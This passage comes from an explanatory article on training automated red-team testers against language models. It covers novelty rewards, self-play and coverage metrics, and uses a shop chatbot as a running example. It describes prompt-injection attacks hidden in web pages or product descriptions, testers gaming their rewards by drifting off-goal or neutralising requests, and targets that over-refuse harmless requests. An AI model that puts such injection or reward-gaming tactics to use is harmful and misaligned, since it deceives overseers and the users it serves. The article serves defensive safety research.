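where β is the weight of the penalty. If the original model writes our two messages equally often and β is 0.1, the split between them is 73% to 27%, so the second failure survives. But harmless messages survive too. If the original model writes harmless messages a million times as often as either of these two, about 99% of what the tester sends will still be harmless. This fits what Hong and colleagues measured. A heavier penalty made the messages more varied and less successful, and no weight they tried gave both variety and success.

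### Distance within a batch

The next idea was to pay for variety directly. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained GPT-2-large as a tester with a reward of two parts:

reward = judge's confidence that the response is harmful + a term for the distance between the messages in a batch

The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

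In one experiment, Casper and colleagues targeted GPT-2-xl, whose own text was toxic less than 1% of the time. The tester's messages raised that rate to 31%, averaged over two runs. When the researchers left the distance term out of the reward, the tester's messages consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them led to toxic text. The toxicity was measured by a different classifier from the ones supplying the reward, so perhaps the tester had found text that the reward classifiers overrated, but this is a guess.

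In another experiment, the tester had to get a GPT-3 model to make false statements. Without the distance term, the tester produced an identical message in 61 of 100 samples. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the term reduced this repetition but didn't eliminate it. All ten messages they print from this experiment are about US party politics.

This kind of diversity term compares messages only with others in the same batch, so a tester could send the same ten dissimilar messages in every batch and receive the full bonus each time.

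### Novelty across the whole of training

Hong and colleagues gave the tester a memory by comparing each message with everything it had written since training began. Their reward is

harm score − KL penalty + randomness bonus + novelty of wording + novelty of meaning

with a weight for each added term. The randomness bonus, usually called an entropy bonus, is higher for messages that the tester itself considers improbable. Novelty of wording falls when a message shares sequences of words with earlier ones, and novelty of meaning falls when its embedding is close to theirs. If the shop's tester has already written "Why is my order late?", the question "Where have my shoes got to?" counts as new wording but only partly as new meaning.

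When the target was GPT-2 continuing film reviews, this tester provoked about as many toxic responses as plain reinforcement learning, using far more varied messages. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it provoked more toxic responses than plain reinforcement learning did. The randomness bonus alone had little effect, and making the tester's word choice more random also worked much less well than the full method. A more random tester can keep switching among messages it has already used, whereas a novelty bonus shrinks each time the tester repeats one.

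Hong and colleagues also report 196 messages that drew toxic responses from Llama-2-7b-chat. That number is doubtful, because none of the four responses printed as examples is abusive. In one, the chatbot explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the judge gives the response a 94% probability of being toxic.

Adding the bonus to the harm score also lets a tester earn reward without provoking a harmful response. The incentive to do this grows as the target gets harder to provoke. Lee and colleagues trained a tester with novelty bonuses against the same Llama model. Its messages had an average cosine distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for their own method, but none provoked a harmful response.

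A novelty bonus based on a long history can also fail to discourage repetition. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiveR-CT* that if novelty depends on the average similarity to all earlier messages, each new message hardly changes the average. Suppose the tester has written 10,000 messages and then finds one whose average similarity to them is 0.1. After the tester repeats it 100 times, the average has risen only to about 0.11, so the message still earns almost the full bonus. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each message only with its nearest neighbours in the history. After a few repetitions, those neighbours are all copies of the message, so it no longer earns a bonus.

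### Harm as a threshold to meet

The second change in DiveR-CT, first released in 2024, concerns the harm score. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference between a response that scores 0.83 and one that scores 0.96 hardly matters to a developer, so the tester shouldn't spend effort on it. Their tester maximises variety on the condition that the average harm score reaches a threshold. In training, this becomes

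reward = variety terms + λ × (harm score − threshold)

The weight λ automatically grows while the average harm is below the threshold and shrinks towards zero while it is above. A designer using a fixed weight has to guess how hard the target will be. Zhao and colleagues found that the success rate of Hong's method dropped sharply when they used it with its usual weights on safety-trained Llama models.

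However, the formula still gives higher-scoring successes a larger reward. With λ = 2 and a threshold of 0.7, a response that scores 0.9 adds 0.4 to the reward and one that scores 0.8 adds 0.2. This preference weakens only as λ falls. The threshold also applies to the average score, so seven responses that score 1 and three that score 0 meet a threshold of 0.7, just as ten responses that score 0.7 do. The measured success rates suggest that scores were mixed in roughly this way, since thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 led to success rates of 87%, 69% and 49%.

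Zhao and colleagues compared testers with similar success rates, which is fairer than comparing a cautious tester with an aggressive one. Higher figures mean more variety. Each figure is an average over three training runs and covers only successful messages.

| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
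| Novelty bonuses | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Novelty bonuses, lower harm weight | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |

DiveR-CT leads on every measure, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. At the highest success rates, it beats the novelty bonuses by 5% in average distance and by 45% in Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set effectively contains.

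The judge also limits how much variety a tester can find, because a variety bonus cannot lead the tester to keep a kind of failure that the judge scores as harmless. Most of these experiments used a hate-speech classifier as the judge. When Zhao and colleagues switched to Llama Guard 2, their tester began to find failures related to cybersecurity, which had not appeared before.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

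Lee and colleagues dropped maximisation altogether. Their tester is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each message with a probability proportional to its reward. If we leave aside how they average several responses, the reward is

R = (harm score)^(1/β) × (likelihood of the message)^(1/γ)

where β and γ control how strongly each part counts. The likelihood keeps the messages readable. Training minimises

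(log(Z × probability of the message / R))²

in which Z is an estimate of the sum of all rewards, learned along the way. The expression is zero when the probability equals R/Z.

For our two failures, with likelihood left out and β = 1, Z should be 1.7. If the tester currently sends the first message 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, the loss is about 0.28 for the first and 2.40 for the second. The strongest correction is therefore to send the second message more often, whereas plain reinforcement learning would push the tester to send it less often. Both losses are zero when the tester sends the first message 53% of the time and the second 47% of the time.

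Strict proportionality works poorly when harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones. A million harmless messages that score 0.001 each have a combined reward of 1,000, so a tester with β = 1 would send our two insulting messages less than 0.2% of the time. Setting β to 0.1 raises every score to the tenth power and makes the harmless messages negligible, but it also changes the split between the two insulting messages to 76% and 24%. At β = 0.01, the tester collapses again and sends the first message almost every time.

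Lee and colleagues ran into this trade-off: depending on β, their tester sacrificed either variety or success. Against Gemma-2b, a safety-trained model, only 11.6% of its messages succeeded. They therefore added a second stage. They collected the messages from training that passed minimum values for harm and likelihood, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, giving each equal weight. Like DiveR-CT, this stage sets a minimum for harm instead of maximizing it. The success rate rose to 85.2%, and the choice of β mattered much less.

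Zhao and colleagues object that this approach needs a collection of human-written attacks to start from and gives the tester no incentive to look for kinds of failure that the collection doesn't cover. Both stages also spread probability over messages rather than failures, so a failure that many wordings can trigger comes up more often than one that needs a particular question. If 900 of the collected messages make the chatbot mock someone's spelling and 100 make it call someone a liar, the tester will trigger the spelling mockery nine times out of ten.

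### Goals, criteria and successive attempts

Beutel and colleagues, whose work OpenAI published in November 2024, build variety into the task before training begins by using the generated goals and yes/no criteria described earlier. A language model writes them either from a few examples or by rewriting records of earlier human tests. The goals only have to differ from one another, because the tester has to find a way to achieve them. If the goal is mockery of a customer's spelling in one episode and an accusation of lying in the next, the tester can't succeed by repeating the same message, provided that the reward depends on the goal.

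An episode in training consists of five successive attempts at the same goal. After each attempt, the tester learns whether it succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones. The reward for an attempt is

success × closeness to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

In the first attempt, the tester is rewarded for staying close to an example, which is a simple message written for the goal. Each goal has different examples, so this makes the tester's messages vary between goals. From the second attempt onwards, the tester is rewarded for messages that differ from its earlier attempts. The reward also favours short messages, because the tester could otherwise make a message look different by adding arbitrary text. The discount factor is 0, so the reward for a later attempt is never credited to an earlier one, and the tester has no reason to plan a sequence.

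The difference term is

1 − highest similarity to any earlier attempt

Because the reward uses the highest similarity, a single near copy is enough to lose it. But all attempts in an episode pursue the same goal, so their embeddings are bound to be similar. Beutel and colleagues therefore find the directions in the embeddings that distinguish the goals and remove them, which leaves mainly style. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for topic and one for style. The attempts (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.4) would have a similarity of 0.67. With the topic removed, their similarity would be −1, because their styles are opposites.

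Hong and colleagues add their reward terms, while Beutel and colleagues multiply theirs, so the contrast between averages and products in SEMA's reward applies here too.

| Message from the shop's tester | Harm | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, but the chatbot stays polite | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Leads to an insult, but repeats an old message | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
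| Leads to an insult and is fairly new | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.360 |

Adding the terms rewards a tester nearly as much for being only new or only harmful as for being both, whereas multiplying them rewards it eight times as much for being both. But the tester learns very little from a product close to zero, so Beutel and colleagues keep the brevity term between 0.5 and 1.

The method was tested on GPT-4 Turbo with 654 goals that were not used to train the tester. In the table, "general success" means that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the response, and "goal success" means that the response met the goal's own criterion. The trained testers' figures are averages over three training runs.

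| Tester | Variety of messages | Variety of style | General success | Goal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed only | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | – |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Novelty bonuses | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goals, single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Goals, successive attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

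The last two testers offer the best compromise on the first three columns of figures. Their messages are about seven times as varied as those of plain reinforcement learning, and most still lead to a harmful response. But they do poorly in the last column. Rewarding difference between attempts made the messages more varied, while the share of attempts that produced the intended failure fell from 15% to 3%.

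The success term explains much of this. In these runs, it was the average of the moderation score and the score on the goal's criterion. A response that scores 0.9 with the moderation classifier and 0.05 on the criterion still earns 0.475, so the tester can largely ignore its goal, and Beutel and colleagues report that it often did. Multiplying the two scores would have tied the reward to the goal. Beutel and colleagues multiply everything else in the reward, but they mention multiplying these two scores only as an option and don't test it.

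A second set of experiments avoided the conflict. The task was indirect prompt injection, in which the tester hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output and the target wrongly follows it. No general classifier can recognise this, so the success term consisted only of the goal's criterion, and every success counted was a success at the stated goal. The instructed model succeeded in 2% of attempts, the tester with single attempts in 32%, and the two with successive attempts in 42% and 35%. Results varied so much between training runs that the order of the three trained testers is uncertain.

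None of these rewards was designed for multi-turn conversations, so applying them there takes some care. If the shop gave its tester a novelty bonus after every turn, the tester could collect five bonuses by changing the subject five times. A single bonus for the whole conversation, multiplied by the conversation's outcome, would reward only new ways to elicit an insult.

### Choosing what to ask for next

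*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One, 2026) starts from a public catalogue of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 ways of presenting them. WildTeaming combines entries at random and has a language model write a message from them. Zymet and colleagues instead train a small network to pick the combination, and leave the model that writes the messages untrained.

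The network is a bandit, a learner whose episodes each consist of one choice and one reward. For every available combination, it predicts an average reward μ and an uncertainty σ, then draws a random number from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. It picks the combination with the highest draw. Suppose a familiar combination has μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3. The unfamiliar one gets the higher draw about a quarter of the time, despite its lower predicted reward. As the network gathers results, σ shrinks and the network explores less. The network gets no separate reward for variety, but a combination that has succeeded once is never used again.

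Zymet and colleagues ran a cautious version, with more uncertainty and therefore more exploration, and an aggressive version with less of both. Each version had 10,000 attempts per target, and Llama Guard 2 was the judge.

| Target and method | Successes | Different requests among them | Different presentations among them | Average similarity of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.146 |
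| Llama-3-70B, cautious | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3-70B, aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.240 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 2,293 | 0.168 |
| Mistral-7B, cautious | 3,626 | 3,021 | 2,904 | 0.152 |
| Mistral-7B, aggressive | 5,673 | 2,613 | 4,068 | 0.237 |

Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version succeeded almost three times as often as the cautious one, but it found a fifth fewer distinct successful requests, and those were more alike. It used each one about four times. The pattern was the same against Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. A developer who looked only at the success rate would choose the aggressive version and learn about fewer problems.

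However, if variety means different ways of presenting a request, the aggressive version produces far more of it, with 2,933 against 1,414. Zymet and colleagues suspect that their targets have defences against particular kinds of request rather than particular presentations. For the shop, requests would correspond roughly to the kinds of insult, and presentations to the ways of provoking them.

These counts record what the network picked, and Llama Guard 2 checked only whether the response was unsafe, so a request counts as successful even if the target produced some other harm. A separate test on HarmBench was stricter because its classifier checks for the particular failure that the goal describes. The aggressive version achieved all the goals against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. Each goal counts only once, so this measures coverage as well as success, but the tester had up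 to 150 attempts per goal. With 150 independent attempts, a 3% chance of success on each gives a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Distinct failures and distinct wording

Suppose two testers each hold 100 conversations with the shop's chatbot, and people sort the insults by hand.

| Failure | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Mocks the customer's spelling | 88 | 10 |
| Calls the customer a liar | 2 | 9 |
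| Sneers at a late payment | 0 | 8 |
| Mocks the customer's accent | 0 | 7 |
| Calls a question stupid | 0 | 6 |
| Success rate | 90% | 40% |
| Failures found | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The first tester has more than twice the success rate of the second but less than half the coverage. An embedding measure might not show the difference in coverage. If the first tester provokes the remark about spelling with 88 quite different messages, and the second opens every conversation the same way, the average distance between messages could easily be greater for the first.

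Counting categories avoids this problem, but the result depends on the list. If the shop merges spelling with accent and lying with late payment, it has three categories instead of five, and the first tester's coverage rises from 40% to 67% without any new conversations. In a real case, Zymet and colleagues grouped the 1,321 requests that the cautious version had used successfully against Llama-3-70B into 14 clusters, but other clustering settings could have produced a different number. Any list also leaves out failures nobody has thought of, so 100% coverage means only that the tester has found everything on the list.

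A plain count also treats a failure that turned up twice like one that turned up 88 times. We can correct for this with the effective number of failures,

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of successes that belong to failure i. It equals the plain count when all failures are equally common and drops towards 1 when one dominates. The first tester gets 1.1 and the second 4.9. The Vendi score applies the same idea to similarities between texts, so it needs no list, but it inherits whatever the similarity measure gets wrong.

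Average distance is also flawed because it can fall when the tester finds more failures. If two successful messages are 0.8 apart and the tester finds three more, each 0.4 from every other message, the average drops from 0.8 to 0.44, although the tester now covers five failures instead of two. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that a small set of dissimilar messages can be diverse without covering much.

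A measure is also less informative when it serves as the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of their tester with a reward for distance from the whole history. It had the highest average distance of the versions compared, 0.411 against 0.391 for the standard one, but a lower Vendi score and less varied wording. These differences are small relative to the spread between runs. Similarly, Beutel and colleagues found that the tester trained with novelty bonuses had seemingly high variety by their measures, but its messages looked fairly uniform when they read them.

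The studies differ a good deal in how close they come to counting failures.

| Study | What it compared | Distinct failures or distinct wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Repeated messages, and samples read by eye | Wording |
| Hong and colleagues | Shared words and embedding distance among successful messages | Wording |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, plus Vendi scores | Wording |
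| Lee and colleagues | Embedding distance among all messages, successful or not | Wording |
| Beutel and colleagues | Embedding distance, style, and success by each goal's criterion | Partly failures |
| Zymet and colleagues | Different requests and presentations, and HarmBench goals achieved | Partly failures |

Embeddings capture a message's topic as well as its wording, but the topic of the customer's message is separate from the nature of the chatbot's insult. Hong and colleagues also evaluated a tester rewarded for getting different responses from the target, which is closer to what a developer needs, but they judged its variety by the tester's own messages. They attribute this method to Casper and colleagues, who measured distances between messages instead, so the comparison doesn't test Casper's reward.

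The shop could instead group the chatbot's responses, putting two conversations together if one repair would prevent both. Lee and colleagues did something comparable on a large scale. They trained copies of Gemma-2b to refuse the messages found by each of several testers, then tried every tester's messages on every copy. The copy trained on the varied messages from their own tester held up best against the other testers based on reinforcement learning, while all the other copies still failed against the messages from Lee and colleagues' tester. Some of the other testers had found hardly any working messages, so the copies trained on them had little to learn from. The copy trained on messages from plain reinforcement learning had plenty of working examples, since those messages had worked 98% of the time, but they were nearly identical.

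## Training the tester against a changing target

A variety bonus changes the tester's reward without changing the chatbot. Retraining the chatbot on the failures found so far also changes the rewards the tester can get, and the developer wants those failures fixed anyway.

Take again the two messages that make the shop's chatbot mock a customer's spelling (scored 0.9) and call a customer a liar (0.8). Without a variety bonus, the tester ends up sending only the first. The shop then teaches the chatbot to answer that message politely, and its score falls to 0.05. If the tester sends the first message with probability p, its expected reward is now

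0.05p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.75p

which is highest at p = 0.

| Round | Score for the spelling message | Score for the liar message | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Send only the spelling message |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | Send only the liar message |

Two rounds can therefore turn up both failures, although neither round rewards variety.

The tester still has to generate the second message during training. By the end of round 1, it may send that message only once in 1,000 attempts. About 97% of GRPO groups of 32 will then not contain it, and the scores in those groups will differ only by noise. The repair also has to remove the failure for more than one wording. If the chatbot has learned to respond politely only to one exact wording, a rephrased question still earns 0.9, and the reward doesn't push the tester to change the subject.

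### Retraining at intervals

*Active Attacks* keeps the tester from staying stuck by resetting it after each round. The method builds on the GFlowNet of Lee and colleagues, and each attempt consists of one message and one reply. During a round, the system collects messages that led to replies Llama Guard 2 classifies as harmful. It then instructs the target to refuse each of these messages and fine-tunes it to refuse without the instruction. Before the next round, the system restores the tester's original weights and clears its stored messages.

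Variety rose with each round and levelled off after five rounds. For one target, retraining added 78 minutes, or 6%, to about 22.5 hours of training. A target retrained one round at a time can lose an early fix while it learns a later one, so the final target learns from the messages of all rounds together.

*Active Attacks* compared testers using the same kind of cross-test as Lee and colleagues, training each copy of a target to refuse 1,024 messages from one tester. The table shows success rates averaged over four small open models.

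| Source of the messages | Original target | Target trained on the GFlowNet's messages | Target trained on Active Attacks' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet alone | 96.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 88.8% | 28.1% | 0.4% |

The plain GFlowNet succeeds more often on the original targets. A developer who compared the two testers only on those targets would choose it, even though its messages leave more than a quarter of the other tester's attacks unblocked.

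The paper's headline result is a gain of more than 400 times in success rate, from 0.07% to 31.28%. Both figures come from a single target model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the second had a standard deviation of 25.5 points over three runs. Each figure is one tester's success rate against the target trained on the other tester's messages, so the two testers faced different versions of the model. If each run tried 1,024 messages, 0.07% is about two successes across all three runs, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio to roughly 320 or 960. The averages in the table are a better guide.

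### Both sides learning at once

In self-play, a model learns by playing against itself or against opponents that learn at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model as both tester and target. As the tester, the model rewrites the requests it receives, making harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. As the target, it answers the rewritten requests. A judge labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.

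The target gets +h for a harmless response and −h for a harmful one. It gets a further +f for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and −f for refusing a harmless request or answering a harmful one. The tester gets the negative of the target's reward, so this part of the reward is zero-sum. With h and f both set to 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Request | Response | Target's reward | Tester's reward |
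|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows would worry the shop, because the chatbot is penalized no more for insulting a polite customer than for refusing to help one. With h = 2 and f = 1, the insult earns −1 and the refusal +1.

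Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that the target answers every message safely at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. They assume that an unsafe response earns the target −1, that a safe one earns it at least 0, and that the target can always refuse, which counts as safe and earns 0. If some message still drew an unsafe response, the tester could send it every time, and the target would score −1. The target could then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

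The proof doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and a response counts as "safe" if the judge rates it safe. The proof also considers only messages that draw an unsafe response every time. If a message draws an insult one time in ten and a reply worth 0.5 otherwise, the target averages 0.35, which is more than the 0 it gets for refusing, so the proof doesn't rule out this behavior. The proof also depends on its assumption about scores. If h and f are equal, an insult to a polite customer isn't worse than a refusal, and the proof no longer covers it.

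In the experiments, self-play produced messages that were 17.8% more varied, on an embedding measure, than those from a tester trained alone against a fixed target. When GPT-4o sorted the messages by tactic, 86.3% of those from the tester trained alone used a single tactic, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Both results describe only the messages, so they don't show that the target failed in more ways. Liu, Jiang and colleagues take the higher perplexity of the self-play messages (24.7 against 8.6) as a sign of novelty, but less natural writing would also raise perplexity.

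The next table shows how safe Qwen2.5-14B became after training. The middle column is for a version trained on a fixed set of attacks. Both trained versions were also trained on ordinary conversation.

| Measure | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
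| Attack success, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play did better on three of these four collections of attacks and about equally well on DAN. The benefit was smaller in multi-turn conversations, possibly because the training game consisted of one message and one reply. The success rate of PAIR, which sends single messages, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, while that of X-Teaming, a multi-turn method, fell only from 76% to 66%.

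### Credit for the target's later turns

A chatbot's reply can be harmless in itself and still lead to an insult later. Suppose a customer jokes about his own spelling in turn 2. The chatbot can joke along or return to the order. Neither reply insults him, but joking along may make an insult in turn 4 more likely.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, train the target to take this into account. They update tester and target in turn over three rounds, with conversations of up to five turns. At a given point, the target writes two alternative replies, and the system continues the conversation from each. The reward for the final state then counts as the value of the reply. Training minimises

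((1/η) × shift in preference − difference in final reward)²

The shift in preference is the change in the log odds that the target picks the first reply over the second, and η controls how far the target moves in one round. If returning to the order leads to a final reward of 0.8 and joking along leads to 0.2, then with η = 1 the odds of returning to the order should grow by a factor of e^(0.8 − 0.2), or about 1.8.

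Xiong and colleagues classify MTSA's tester as greedy, but Guo, Li and colleagues, who developed MTSA, report that the tester's messages are also compared on the reward for the final state.

After three rounds, the final MTSA tester's success rate against Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. It fell to 52.5% with HARM and 48.5% with MART, two earlier methods that also alternate between training the tester and the target. The comparison favours MTSA because its target had trained against earlier versions of the same tester. It also doesn't isolate the effect of crediting later turns.

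### Self-play at OpenAI

OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026), a page published in July, introduces an internal tester whose training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. GPT-Red mainly tests for prompt injection, especially instructions hidden in text that the target model reads while it works. For the shop, this could be a supplier's product description that contains an instruction for the chatbot to issue a refund.

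*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which the tester may edit one piece of untrusted material per episode, such as an email or a web page. The tester can try out drafts on the target, but only its final version counts. It earns reward if the target follows the hidden instruction, and the target earns reward for resisting and finishing its original task.

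In early runs with a single target, the tester often settled on one narrow class of attack, even though the target was also learning. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on the two-failure example. Training against many targets with different weaknesses worked better, because no single attack succeeded against all of them.

According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, and human testers succeeded in 13%. The scenarios came from an in-house copy of a public competition. OpenAI's page doesn't give the number of attempts each side had.

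Training also explains only part of the gap between GPT-Red and the humans. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 without this training roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of trials. The researchers add that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

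Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks over several turns and on getting a model to produce prohibited content, but they don't give a failure rate for either. A tester for the shop's chatbot would need both skills, so the 84% is a poor guide to how GPT-Red would do there.

### Closing off the easy wins

If the reward penalises only harm, the target can avoid penalties by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues give the example of LLM-LAT, another safety-training method, which removed nearly all harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B but also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

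The refusal term f counteracts this, provided that the target regularly receives harmless requests. MTSA adds a score for helpfulness, and GPT-Red's opponents have to finish their original task. Even with these terms, the target may become worse at ordinary conversation. Self-play without extra training on ordinary conversation lowered Qwen2.5-14B's win rate from 36.9% to 21.0% in a general comparison of answers, compared with 38.1% when that training was included.

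The retraining step in Active Attacks pairs every successful message with a refusal, so when the judge mistakes a harmless exchange for a success, the target is trained to refuse a harmless message. One success printed in the paper is a question about treating tetanus, which the target had answered with ordinary medical information. The retrained target's scores held up on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't include harmless requests that look suspicious.

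It isn't always clear whether a safeguard has worked. Guo, Li and colleagues write that wrongful refusals rose by 5.62%, but in their results for Zephyr on XSTest, a test of such refusals, they fell from 28.3% to 23.1%.

The tester can cheat as well, by changing the request until nothing harmful is left in it. In the self-play game, a refused harmful request costs the tester h + f, but a harmless request that the target wrongly refuses costs it only h − f. Against a cautious target, it therefore pays to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues give the tester +v if the rewritten request is still harmful or harmless like the original, and −v if it isn't. Keeping a harmful request harmful then earns

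−(h + f) + v

and making it harmless earns

−(h − f) − v.

The first is higher only if v is greater than f, so a faithfulness reward that is too small doesn't remove the incentive.

Wallace and colleagues use filters instead and give invalid attacks a reward of 0. They reject messages that don't resemble a plausible conversation. When the goal is to elicit prohibited content, they also reject messages that already contain it and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation. The shop would similarly have to reject a message that asks the chatbot to translate an insult.

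Simple programmatic checks can leave loopholes too. One of OpenAI's test rules banned emojis and symbols, and a tester won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program treated as a violation.

### A safer target or a weaker tester

When both the tester and the chatbot learn, the tester's success rate can't show which of them has changed. Suppose the success rate of the shop's tester falls from 60% in the first round to 20% in the fifth. The chatbot may have become safer, or the tester may have stopped learning and drifted towards messages that don't work. To help tell which happened, the shop can save a copy of both after every round and test pairs from different rounds.

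| Pair | Chatbot has become safer | Tester has become weaker |
|---|---|---|
| First tester, first chatbot | 60% | 60% |
| Fifth tester, fifth chatbot | 20% | 20% |
| First tester, fifth chatbot | 10% | 58% |
| Fifth tester, first chatbot | 75% | 22% |

Running a fixed tester against successive versions of the chatbot shows how the chatbot has changed, and running successive versions of the tester against a fixed chatbot shows how the tester has changed.

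Wallace and colleagues compared saved versions of the tester and target from a self-play run. The tester's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist its current approach. But later testers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the target, so the dips did not mean the tester was getting worse.

MTSA's results also allow both comparisons. The final tester's success rate fell from 74.5% against Zephyr to 42.5%, 30.5% and 23.5% against its successors. Against six fixed target models, the testers from the three rounds averaged 58.1%, 61.1% and 63.9%. The target improved much more than the tester did. Each rate is based on 200 goals, so a single step of 3 points could be chance, but the last tester beat the first on all six models.

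A fixed tester can miss weaknesses in the target, which may have learned to resist little beyond that tester's messages. Testing the target with methods that weren't used in training is a useful check. RedQueen and ActorAttack are two such methods. Against MTSA's final version of Zephyr, RedQueen's success rate fell from 57.5% to 19.5% and ActorAttack's from 43.5% to 12.5%, so the repairs carried over to attacks from outside the training.

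In OpenAI's tests, a model's measured resistance depended heavily on the choice of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which learned from GPT-Red's attacks, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the message itself. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on hidden instructions, using strong attacks and entire types of task that they had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks.

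Results against a fixed chatbot can also mislead, because the fifth tester may do badly against the first chatbot only because it has forgotten failures that the shop repaired long ago. It could still be the best tester for the current version. The shop can check whether the chatbot has become harder to provoke by training a new tester from scratch against the fifth chatbot, with the same judge, turn limit and amount of training as in the first round. If the new tester also gets stuck near 20%, the chatbot has become harder to provoke for this kind of tester. If it reaches 60%, the old tester had stopped learning.

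Each of these comparisons should also include ordinary customer questions, because a chatbot that refuses to talk to anyone would reduce all these success rates to zero.
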